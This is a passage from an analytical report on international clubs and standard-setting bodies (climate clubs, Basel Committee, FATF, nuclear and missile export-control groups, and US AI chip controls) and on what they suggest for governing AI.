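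In about 12 percent of the cases Nordhaus examined, a country or region was worse off with the club than without it. Most of these cases involved South Africa and a region he called Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon for each dollar of output and which had to choose between expensive cuts and expensive tariffs. When he set the worldwide harm from emissions at $25 a tonne, South Africa did best with a minimum carbon price of $9, China with $14 and the EU with $38. Every region still preferred a club with a modest carbon price to no club, including regions that stayed out, because they benefited from the members' cuts. A club that the EU designed for itself could bring in countries that would have chosen much weaker terms, so their membership would not show that they thought the terms were fair.

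### A tipping point at 25 states

A trade penalty can also change the outcome in the earlier example of 100 identical states. In that example, each unit of restraint benefits every state by 1 and takes 3.5 from the state that provides it, and a stable group has only four members. Suppose each member imposes a trade penalty that takes 0.1 from every outsider. Each outsider's loss then grows with the club, and is 0.1k when the club has k members.

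When there are k members, an outsider receives k from their restraint and loses a tenth of that to the penalty, which leaves 0.9k. If it joins, there are k + 1 members, and its net gain is k + 1 − 3.5, or k − 2.5.

| Current members | Outsider's gain if it stays out | Its gain if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 40 | 36.0 | 37.5 |
| 99 | 89.1 | 96.5 |

Once 25 states are in, the next one breaks even by joining, and every state after that gains. The club then grows until it includes all 100. No state wants to leave the full club, since its payoff would drop from 96.5 to 89.1.

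But the group of four is still stable. A fifth state would get 3.6 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so a club that starts with four members stays at four unless many states join at once. The founders could write a treaty that takes effect once 30 states have signed, which is more credible than requiring all 100. If one of the first 30 held out, the other 29 might go ahead without it, but the holdout would then have a good reason to join.

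Nordhaus's results largely avoid this difficulty because his test of a club's stability let any group of regions join or leave the club together if all of them would gain. In the 100-state example, the 96 outsiders could all join at once. Real governments would have to coordinate the move, and each would want to know that enough of the others would follow through.

### When penalties hurt the members

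So far, penalties in the 100-state example have cost the members nothing. In practice, a tariff raises prices for the importing country's consumers, and the country it targets may retaliate. A large economy can sometimes still gain overall, because foreign companies cut their prices to keep its customers. The next table shows how much these effects matter in the example.

| Effect on each member of penalising one outsider | Members needed before another state gains by joining |
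|---|---|
| Gains 0.05 | 0 |
| No effect | 26 |
| Loses 0.05 | 50 |
| Loses 0.1 | 63 |

If penalties bring in as much as they cost the member imposing them, even the first state gains by acting alone. If a penalty hurts the member as much as the outsider, the club needs 63 members before it starts to grow by itself. Each of those 63 would lose 3.7 by penalising the remaining 37 states, which is more than its own restraint costs, so members might announce penalties and quietly fail to enforce them. This loss shrinks as outsiders join and disappears once every state is a member, so costly penalties mainly make it harder to start a club.

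Nordhaus assumed that members gain from small tariffs and that nobody retaliates. In his example of the United States, $36.7 billion of the annual benefit of joining comes from the tariffs it would charge others. If those tariffs brought no net gain, joining would still be worth $7.4 billion, but if they cost the United States more than that, it would do better to stay out.

To prevent retaliation, Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and ban countermeasures. The WTO makes decisions by consensus, so any country that expected to pay the tariffs could block the amendments. Tarr (2026), in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, proposes working within the existing rules instead. His club would add a surcharge of at most 10 percent on imports from non-members and exempt listed products that help the environment. Nordhaus thought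 it a mistake to fit a uniform tariff into current law, because doing so would raise doubts about its legitimacy and durability.

Barrett argued in 2003 that linking climate cooperation to trade would hurt the members. Hovi and colleagues reply that countries sometimes accept losses from trade sanctions if they think the cause is important enough. Countries may do so in a short dispute, but a climate club would have to keep its penalties credible for decades. An AI club that withheld chips would face a similar problem, because its own companies would lose sales.

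### Founders with large markets

A climate club can work even if outsiders can retaliate with their own trade taxes, according to a later model in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025). It uses data on 18 industries in 13 major countries, the EU and five groups of other countries. In the model, a few founders move first, and the others then decide whether to join. Members trade freely with one another and charge outsiders whatever tariffs benefit the members most.

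Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price that every country would accept rather than face the club's tariffs. With the EU and the United States as founders, that price was $53 a tonne, and world emissions fell by 18.6 percent. Adding China as a founder raised the price to $89 and the cut to 28 percent, which is 68 percent of the cut that an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. With the EU as the only founder, the club achieved 33 percent of the ideal cut.

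In all three versions, every country ended up joining the club, so members never had to charge the tariffs. The small group was a way of reaching a universal agreement, and what it could demand depended on how much outsiders needed its markets. This is a reason to start with the largest economies, even if smaller countries are keener.

However, the model starts with founders that are already committed. It does not explain why the United States or China would commit, and China was among the regions that wanted a low carbon price in Nordhaus's model. If the two countries would found a club only on weak terms, including them could make its commitments shallower, even though their markets were supposed to make deeper commitments possible.

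### Paying countries to join

Clubs can also attract outsiders with rewards. In the model that Hovi and colleagues describe, a few enthusiastic governments start a club whose members each spend 1 percent of national income on cutting emissions. Reluctant governments join only if they expect to gain. The model leaves out trade sanctions and tests three inducements:

- *Benefits for members only.* Suppose these were worth about as much as the trade agreement that the EU and the United States were negotiating at the time. All but one of the starting groups then grew until they covered between a third and two thirds of world emissions.
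- *Promises to do more if others join.* These usually failed when the club used them alone, although the EU and the United States could bring in China this way. Combined with members-only benefits, they often produced clubs covering around 80 percent of emissions.
- *Payments to new members.* Either the EU or the United States could finance a club covering more than half of world emissions for $60 billion to $70 billion a year.

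Results were far worse when the researchers made all countries identical, so the 100-state example probably understates what a few large emitters could do. Even so, full participation required assumptions that Hovi and colleagues considered unrealistic, such as poor countries helping to pay rich ones.

Nordhaus left payments out of his model because he thought they would make clubs unstable. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split. Two of them could take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and then another pair could overturn that deal. In Dutta and Mateen's (2025) model, by contrast, payments make clubs larger. A club has at most three members without them, but half of all countries join if members can pay non-members. The disagreement is partly about whether countries can keep reopening the deal. A fixed payment for joining avoids the fight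 over the split, though members would still have to agree on who pays.

### Three kinds of club

Real climate clubs have used few of these tools. *Climate clubs* (Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl, 2021) helps explain why by sorting clubs into three types.

A normative club is open to any government that supports its goal, which for the Powering Past Coal Alliance is ending coal power. Such clubs are easy to set up because they avoid arguments about who pays, but they may change little. Unger cites research showing that most of the alliance's members had no coal power when they joined or had already made great progress in phasing it out.

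A bargaining club brings together powerful countries, including reluctant ones, to negotiate. The Major Economies Forum, with 17 members, was supposed to help the 2009 Copenhagen conference succeed, but it mostly hosted discussion and produced no agreement on cutting emissions. Falkner and colleagues note that bargaining clubs often agree only to what their least willing members will accept, because they choose members for power rather than ambition.

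Nordhaus's proposal is a transformational club, which has binding rules, benefits for members and penalties for rule-breakers or outsiders. Falkner and colleagues consider this type the hardest to create. A club of the EU and the United States would need strong laws on both sides and probably a treaty, which would be hard to secure in the United States because the country is so divided over climate policy. Falkner and colleagues argue that Nordhaus shows how a club would work once it existed but not how governments could agree to set one up.

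Unger (2026) found no transformational climate clubs and none that charged tariffs. The G7 countries launched the Climate Club in 2022. Germany then recruited countries from the global South to make it more representative, and it grew to 46 members. It grew without the penalties that Nordhaus expected to drive such growth. The club is closest to a normative club, and joining requires little of governments. Its growth is therefore weak evidence about whether 46 countries would accept a demanding carbon price.

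The EU and the United States came closer to a transformational club in their talks on steel and aluminium between 2021 and 2024. They discussed taxing all steel imports whose emissions exceeded a set level and meant to let other countries join later. But according to Unger, the United States wanted to keep China out, while the EU may have hoped that the club would push China to make cleaner steel. A penalty can bring a country into a club only if the country can escape the penalty by changing its behaviour. If the founders want to exclude that country whatever it does, it has no reason to change and some reason to build a rival group. Several of the diplomats, officials and academics whom Falkner and colleagues interviewed worried about competing clubs.

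Among the AI proposals, MIRI's coalition would be a transformational club, with rewards and sanctions, while the G7, with its code for AI developers, is closer to a normative club. Strict climate clubs are hard to found, which is a stronger objection to MIRI's plan than to the G7's code, although governments might accept stricter rules if they feared a sudden catastrophe.

### The EU's carbon border charge

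The EU has introduced a carbon duty of the kind Nordhaus thought too weak. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism entered its definitive phase in January 2026 and covers imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must pay for the carbon released in producing these goods, and they start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027.

Unger treats the charge as EU domestic policy rather than a club. It resembles a club in one way, because the EU deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. Suppose making a batch of steel releases 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80 a tonne. If the producer's country has no carbon price, the importer owes the EU €8,000. If that country charges €30 a tonne, €3,000 goes to its treasury and €5,000 to the EU. By pricing carbon, a foreign government can therefore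 collect money that would otherwise go to the EU, while the total charge stays the same.

This incentive appears to have influenced Türkiye, which sends a large share of its exports to the EU. In July 2025 its parliament passed a climate law that provided for a carbon market. Türkiye had been preparing one for years, so the charge probably explains the timing of the law better than the decision to create a market. Britain already had a carbon price, and in May 2025 it agreed to work towards linking its carbon market with the EU's, which would exempt its exporters from the charge. This is the closest any of these countries has come to joining, but it requires little that Britain was not already doing.

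Other governments resisted: Russia filed a WTO complaint in May 2025, and India's commerce minister threatened to retaliate. Falkner and colleagues had predicted in 2021 that high carbon tariffs were more likely to provoke retaliation or legal challenges than to attract other major emitters. Both responses fit that prediction, although exporters can still comply with a charge that their government opposes.

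All of these governments acted before any importer had to buy a certificate, so they were responding to the prospect of the charge. Their actions don't show whether the charge reduces emissions. A good test would compare countries that sell a lot of steel and cement to the EU with similar countries that do not, and check whether the first group cut emissions more. The test should cover emissions across each economy, because companies could send their cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere.

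Farrokhi and Lashkaripour expect carbon border taxes to have little direct effect on emissions. In their model, even the best-designed ones cut world emissions by only another 1.3 percent, which is 3.4 percent of the further cut that ideal carbon pricing could achieve. Border taxes miss goods that countries do not trade, and they make fossil fuels cheaper for countries with no carbon price, which then burn more. The model also taxes each company at its industry's national average, so no company can lower its tax by becoming cleaner. The EU lets importers report a plant's actual emissions, which should make its charge somewhat more effective than the taxes in the model.

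A country's ability to resist also depends on its size. In August 2025 the EU promised the United States more flexibility in applying the charge, as part of a wider trade deal. Unger notes that countries in the global South are less able than richer countries to comply with the EU's rules. Most of them also have smaller markets to bargain with, so they have less chance of winning exceptions.

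## How financial standards made by a few bind the rest

Two groups of regulators have spread financial rules across most of the world without using a treaty or tariffs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much of its own money a bank needs to cover losses. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Neither group can make law, even for its own members, but governments that had no part in drafting the standards have copied them into national law.

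| | Basel Committee | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1974 | 1989 |
| Founders | Central banks of the Group of Ten rich countries, joined by Luxembourg | The G7, the European Commission and eight other countries |
| Members now | 28 jurisdictions | 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations |
| Reach | More than 100 countries adopted its first capital rule | More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards |

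A jurisdiction is usually a country, but it can be a territory with its own financial laws, such as Hong Kong. FATF (2026) still lists Russia among its 38 member jurisdictions, although it suspended Russia's membership in February 2023.

In 1988, the Basel Committee set its first capital rule, under which international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that lent $100 million to ordinary companies needed $8 million. Long-term loans to a bank in an OECD country counted at a fifth of their value, so $100 million of them required $1.6 million. The same loans to a bank in Brazil or Kenya required the full $8 million, and neither country had a seat on the committee.

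### How the rules travel

The 1988 rule began as a deal between the United States and Britain, announced in January 1987 after their regulators had struggled to get a common standard through the Basel Committee. Foreign banks could hardly avoid doing business in London and New York, and they had reason to fear that the two governments would apply the rule to them there. Japan and the other committee members reached an agreement with the two countries within a year.

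Access to those markets still gives outsiders a reason to follow the standards. Since 1991, a foreign bank that wants to open a branch in the United States has generally had to show that its home regulator supervises its whole business. Refusing one bank a licence costs the host country far less than imposing a tariff on all of another country's exports.

Financial standards also bind countries through payments. A Kenyan bank that needs to pay a supplier in dollars usually does so through an account at a large foreign bank, called a correspondent. Most dollar payments pass through banks in the United States, so a bank that no correspondent will serve can barely use the world's main trading currency. If FATF reports that Kenya's controls are weak, the correspondent may check Kenyan payments more closely. Suppose the account earns the correspondent $50,000 a year and the extra checks cost $60,000.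 The correspondent will probably close the account, even if the Kenyan bank has done nothing wrong.

National law sometimes requires these checks. British banks must apply them to customers in countries on FATF's black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Since 30 June 2026, banks no longer have to apply them automatically for countries on the milder grey list. The EU keeps its own list, which still included Monaco after FATF took it off the grey list in October, according to Brodie's *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (2026).

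The IMF and the World Bank, to which nearly every state belongs, help to spread standards that much smaller groups wrote. They began assessing countries' financial systems in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Their staff compare bank supervision with the Basel Committee's principles and money-laundering controls with FATF's recommendations. A government that wants a loan may then have to promise to fix the weaknesses the staff found.

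FATF relies on peer review. About once a decade, experts from other governments and international organisations visit each country to rate its laws against 40 recommendations and how well its system works on 11 outcomes. Nine regional bodies, such as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, organise reviews of countries outside FATF. Officials from those countries can serve as reviewers, and their regional body can speak at FATF's meetings, but FATF's members decide on the standards and the lists.

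### From the first blacklist to the grey list

FATF's members at first rejected blacklists in favour of peer pressure, but in 2000 they began naming "non-cooperative" countries and territories. They had listed 23 by the end of 2001, none of them a FATF member, and they removed the last, Myanmar, in 2006. Russia, Israel and Indonesia were on the list and later joined FATF.

Most of the 23 changed their laws, but the list was not the only pressure on them. Nauru, which complied reluctantly, also faced an American embargo. The IMF thought the blacklist clashed with its own cooperative approach. It agreed to a trial of money-laundering assessments in 2002 on condition that FATF held off on a new round of listings.

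The present system dates from about 2010 and has two lists. A country on the grey list has promised to fix its weaknesses by agreed dates. FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on financial dealings with countries on the black list or, in the worst cases, to restrict those dealings. FATF members can be put on the grey list too, as Türkiye was in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, though both have since come off.

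FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026, none of them FATF members. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). That leaves 18 if FATF added none. FATF also warned Vietnam about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026). The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

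### Do banks punish listed countries?

The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that FATF has enlisted global banks as unofficial enforcers. On her account, banks and investors pull back from listed countries, and governments change their laws to win them back or to avoid being listed. She found that listed countries were quicker to bring their terrorist financing laws into line with FATF's standards. In the Philippines and Thailand, fear of the lists led officials and industry groups to push for reform.

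Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse linked listing to a fall of about 14 percent in cross-border bank lending. A 2021 IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) studied records of payments between banks and found that payments into listed countries fell by up to 10 percent, but found no fall in payments out.

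Case Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets punish listed countries at all. Gaps in the data had reduced Morse's sample from 47 countries to ten. When Case Ruchala and Nance reran the comparison with all 47 and 88 that had never been listed, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They found no clear effect on foreign direct investment either.

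These results don't show that listing is harmless. The simple comparison makes a fall of much more than 6 percent unlikely. But a more careful method, which allows for countries joining the list at different times, gives a range from a 35 percent fall to a 26 percent rise. Morse's estimate of 14 percent is well within that range.

Case Ruchala and Nance also interviewed people at companies that help banks vet their customers. Banks may screen customers against hundreds of lists, and they can buy detailed information about a particular customer, which is more useful than a warning about a whole country. Thirteen global banks wrote a standard 107-question form for vetting other banks, and none of the questions mentions FATF's lists.

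Governments nonetheless act as if being listed would do them serious harm. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". If Case Ruchala and Nance are right, FATF's influence depends largely on this belief. That makes the system easier for members to maintain, since they rarely have to carry out a burdensome penalty. The belief could also weaken if several large countries stayed on the grey list and suffered no visible harm.

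### Passing laws and enforcing them

Governments have found it much easier to pass FATF's rules than to make them work. FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36 percent in 2012. On company ownership, about half of the assessed countries had the necessary laws, but only 9 percent were getting effective results.

Banks do not always follow FATF's rules either. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by posing as customers whose requests should have raised suspicion. Mentioning FATF's rules while asking a bank to ignore them made no significant difference to how banks responded. Banks in the leading financial powers were among the least compliant.

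The United States, one of FATF's founders, has weakened its rules on disclosing company ownership. In August 2026 it permanently exempted American companies from reporting who owns them, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The original rule would have covered about 32 million companies. FATF's reviewers estimated the narrower rule would cover 11,667 foreign companies a year. On 1 December FATF rated American ownership transparency "Low", the same rating as in 2016, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026).

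FATF gave the United States three years to make the main improvements and will monitor it more closely, but did not put it on the grey list. The country did well on nine of the 11 outcomes, so its absence from the list does not by itself prove favouritism. But unlike a small country with weak ownership rules, the United States does not have to worry that its banks will lose their dollar accounts.

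### Basel rules in poorer countries

Many poorer countries have adopted banking rules designed for much larger and more complex banks. Basel II, the committee's 2004 standard, let big banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Smaller banks could rely on borrowers' credit ratings, but few companies in poor countries are rated. Regulators also need specialists to check the calculations, but private banks can often pay those specialists more.

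In *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), Emily Jones and colleagues examined 11 cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They found that governments often adopted Basel standards to reassure foreign investors or to help local banks expand abroad, even when the rules did not suit the risks at home. Angola adopted standards but did little to enforce them. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out and had less reason to impress them, largely avoided the newer standards. This contrast suggests that the pressure to adopt standards works mainly through a country's financial ties, and that a government with few ties can ignore it.

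Weak enforcement may sometimes be sensible for a regulator that must appear to follow international standards, since strict enforcement could tie up scarce staff on risks that local banks barely face. Tighter capital and anti-money-laundering rules have also made banks less willing to finance trade with developing countries, which hurts exporters there. Outsiders often respond with resentful compliance, much of it only on paper.

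### Why the Basel Committee doubled in size

The 2008 financial crisis badly damaged the Basel Committee's credibility. The crisis began among banks in the committee's member countries, and several of those banks had met its capital standards shortly before they collapsed or needed rescue. Outsiders could now doubt the founding members' expertise as well as their right to make the rules alone. In November 2008 the G20's leaders called on the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership.

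In 2009 the committee grew from 13 members to 27 by admitting China, India, Brazil and the other G20 countries that were not yet members, along with Hong Kong and Singapore. The EU later became the 28th member.

The enlarged Basel Committee agreed on stricter rules, and faster. It published Basel III in December 2010, less than two years after the enlargement began, whereas the earlier 13 members had spent five years on Basel II. The minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, rose from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, with a further buffer of 2.5 percent. The financial crisis probably explains most of the speed and strictness, and the founders still had far more experience of the committee's work, but doubling the membership did not prevent a stricter agreement.

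Countries with a seat on the Basel Committee did not always comply with its standards. In 2014 the committee's reviewers judged the EU's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", although European countries had helped write the standard. Most developing countries still had no seat.

### Certifying countries for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues drew on FATF's example in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) to propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or AI systems. Its inspectors would check whether a country's regulators met international standards for overseeing civilian AI, and the country would regulate its own companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips and other inputs.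 A country might have to enforce both restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The proposal relies mainly on market access, with FATF-style reviews to decide who qualifies. Governments would impose the penalty by law, so it would not depend on banks or investors paying attention to a list. Making enforcement a condition of certification would also give members a reason to apply the penalties they announced. The import ban would be fairly easy to apply to AI services that companies sell directly, but much harder to apply to ordinary goods, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a carmaker used an uncertified model to design its brakes.

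A bank needs the dollar clearing system for each new payment, so the United States can cut it off at any time. AI has no chokepoint that works quite like this. A chip keeps working after its sale, so chip controls are better at holding back newcomers than at punishing a country that already has many. Rented computing power and models that run on a company's own servers are closer to dollar clearing, because the provider can close a customer's account immediately. Nobody can recall open-weight models after their release.

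The dollar also has no rival of similar importance, while a country that lost access to American models could turn to Chinese ones only some months behind. The threat would therefore be much stronger if both leading AI states enforced it. But if one of them failed its own review, the other members would have to ban AI products their economies depended on, or let that state keep a certificate it had not earned.

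## Export-control groups and the contest over AI supply chains

Supplier states use export-control groups to coordinate which dangerous technologies they withhold, and from whom. They were doing this decades before Trager and colleagues proposed withholding chips from uncertified countries.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the oldest of the three main export-control groups, formed in response to India's explosion of a nuclear device in May 1974. The device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, met in London the next year and later published common rules for nuclear exports. The G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. In 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War group through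 which the United States and its allies had kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc.

| | NSG | MTCR | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nuclear materials, equipment and related goods | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Conventional weapons, and civilian goods with military uses |
| Members | 48 | 35 | 42 |
| Russia | Member | Member | Member |
| China | Joined in 2004 | Outside | Outside |
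| India | Outside | Joined in 2016 | Joined in 2017 |

Members of each group agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each government writes the list into its own law and licenses exports itself. A German company that wants to sell a machine tool precise enough to make parts for uranium centrifuges has to apply to the German government. If Germany refuses, it tells the other NSG members, and they are supposed to consult Germany before approving the same sale. Otherwise the order would go to a competitor. Under the looser Wassenaar rules, a member can approve a sale that another has refused and report it afterwards, whereas CoCom's members could veto one another's sensitive exports.

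Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally required any state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state to accept international inspections at all its nuclear sites before it can buy a reactor or fuel. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime refuse by default to export any missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

All three groups decide by consensus, including on new members. Every state that joins can therefore block later applicants.

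### What denial did to weapons programmes

In the 1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up its purchase and France pulled out of the Pakistani project. This closed off one route to a bomb in both countries, but only Pakistan was determined to find another. South Korea, which relied on the United States for its defence, never built a bomb. Pakistan enriched uranium instead, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts that its agents bought from European companies.

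Many of the parts Pakistan needed were too ordinary to appear on early control lists. Iraq exploited the same weakness in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its secret nuclear programme from companies in NSG countries. The NSG responded with a second list, of goods with both nuclear and other uses.

Missile controls probably helped end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. The MTCR made parts harder to get, and Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s. But Argentina was also short of money, and its new government wanted better relations with the United States.

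India's rockets are a clearer case of delay. In 1991 India's space agency arranged to buy cryogenic engines from Russia, along with the technology to make them. These engines burn very cold liquid fuel and can lift heavy satellites. The United States objected that the sale broke MTCR rules and imposed sanctions on the agencies involved. Russia then agreed to sell finished engines without the technology. India developed its own and first flew one successfully in 2014, more than two decades after the original deal. The United States had delayed India's satellite launches far more than its missile programme, which continued throughout because India's long-range missiles used solid fuel.

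These cases suggest that denial usually makes a programme slower and more expensive, and that governments abandon programmes only when they also have other reasons to stop. But the cases may understate the effect of the controls, because the controls probably deterred some governments from starting a programme, and those decisions leave little evidence.

### India's path through the three groups

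Denying India nuclear supplies also hurt its power stations more than its weapons program. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation after India's 1974 test, so India finished a half-built Canadian-designed reactor itself and then built more like it. India still tested more nuclear weapons in 1998, but it had little uranium of its own, and by 2008 fuel shortages had cut its reactors' output to around half of capacity.

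In 2005 the United States, which wanted closer ties with India, offered to help it return to nuclear trade. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and let inspectors into the civilian ones. It also agreed to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and bring its export laws into line with the NSG and MTCR lists. In exchange for access, India was now applying rules that suppliers had designed partly to restrain it.

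The NSG then had to exempt India from its requirement for inspections at every site. All 45 members at the time had to accept the exemption, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted. American leaders lobbied hard, India publicly repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons, and the last objectors gave way in September 2008. India could now buy uranium and reactors without opening its weapons sites to inspectors. Its reactors' output recovered, but India still had no say in the group's rules.

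India's membership came more slowly. Italy blocked India's MTCR application in 2015, reportedly because of a dispute over two Italian marines whom India had accused of killing fishermen. India joined the MTCR in June 2016 and Wassenaar in December 2017.

India also applied to the NSG in 2016, and China has blocked it ever since. China argues that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never signed, or that the group should first agree on criteria for all non-signatories. Pakistan, China's partner and also a non-signatory, applied in the same month as India. India's different results in the three groups owe more to who their members were than to its record on exports, since China had no vote in the MTCR or Wassenaar.

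Over four decades, India responded to exclusion by building substitutes, then by complying from outside, and finally by joining where it could. Its success is weak evidence that the groups are open to any state that meets their standards, because India also had a large market and American support. Pakistan got no exemption, but suppliers had good reason to treat it differently after Khan's network sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

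### How Russia holds up Wassenaar

Russia was a founding member of Wassenaar, even though CoCom had existed to keep technology from the Soviet Union. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other members cut off its access to chips and machine tools but still needed its consent to update the control list. Russia has since blocked many changes, and expelling it would also require consensus.

A control list goes out of date quickly when chips and quantum computers improve every year. Spain, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands have therefore added similar new controls to their national laws since 2023. The United States did the same in September 2024. It also let companies ship many of the newly controlled items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which rewarded governments for adopting them. The EU added several of the blocked items to its common list in 2025.

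When some Wassenaar members adopt new controls outside the group, they avoid Russia's veto, and Wassenaar's older controls stay in force. But members that have not adopted the new controls, such as India, have no duty to apply them, and a Chinese buyer can look for a supplier there. This has mattered little so far for most of the newest technology, because few countries can make it.

### American chip controls since 2022

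The United States did not wait for Wassenaar to act on AI chips.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to China of leading AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| July to September 2023 | Japan and then the Netherlands require licences for advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | The United States restricts chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
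| January 2025 | The Biden administration sorts the world into three tiers for access to chips |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration withdraws the tiers before companies have to comply |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The United States agrees to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip |
| November 2026 | The US Commerce Department moves to restrict Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad |

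The first rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and the other on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia cut the data speed of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, left its processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The United States closed this gap a year later, but Chinese developers had already bought large numbers of modified chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a similar type of chip.

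American controls on chipmaking equipment would have achieved much less without the Netherlands and Japan. ASML's most advanced machines had never gone to China, because the Dutch government had withheld a licence since 2019. In 2023 the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's older machines and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment, though neither government named China in its rule. The three countries could do this without a treaty or a new organisation because their companies dominated the market.

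The three-tier rule was far broader. The United States and 18 allies would have had almost unrestricted access to chips. About 120 countries in the middle tier would have faced limits, with a standard allowance of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country over about three years. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes would have got none. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) notes that India was in the middle tier and would have needed licences. So would Poland, even though it belongs to the EU and NATO. The Trump administration said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

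As of December 2026, the United States still restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but its policy has changed direction several times. In 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and reversed the decision within months. Such reversals make it harder for other suppliers to plan and for Washington to ask them to give up sales.

### Slower and more self-reliant

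China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, so the export controls cannot account for all of its progress. But the controls did give Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on older ASML machines. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying even Nvidia's H20, so the shift to Chinese chips was partly Beijing's choice. In November 2026, when a journalist asked about further American restrictions, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China's progress relied on "independent innovation and open cooperation" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026).

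But domestic chips have not filled the gap. The projection Anthropic cites implies that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in relative terms, even if its output grows. According to Bhandari, Chinese companies are so short of chips and equipment that they have to serve customers at home first and give up markets such as India. The shortage has therefore also slowed the spread of Chinese AI hardware abroad.

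The effect on models is smaller. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's computing power can match the leader's current model in about 16 months, which is consistent with the lead Anthropic thought tighter controls could secure. By the same arithmetic, the actual gap of about six months corresponds to about 40 percent of the leader's computing power. Chinese developers may have made up the difference by renting chips, smuggling them, copying American models or training more efficiently. The comparison is rough because no single American company controls all of the country's chips.

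Export controls have probably both slowed China and sped up its efforts to develop substitutes. So far they seem to have slowed it more in chips, where ASML's machines are very hard to replace, than in AI models, where knowledge spreads easily. The balance could change if Chinese companies learn to make competitive equipment, because the United States would then lose both customers and leverage. India needed about two decades to replace Russia's rocket engines, but the technology it had to match wasn't changing, while Chinese chipmakers have to catch up with competitors that are still improving.

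### Pax Silica

Chip controls keep technology from China, but American companies depend on China too, especially for rare earths, which are metals that go into magnets and electronics. China restricted exports of several rare earths in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure every stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

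Pax Silica's founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The group had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. Membership counts vary because some include only countries that signed the founding declaration, while others add participants such as Taiwan.

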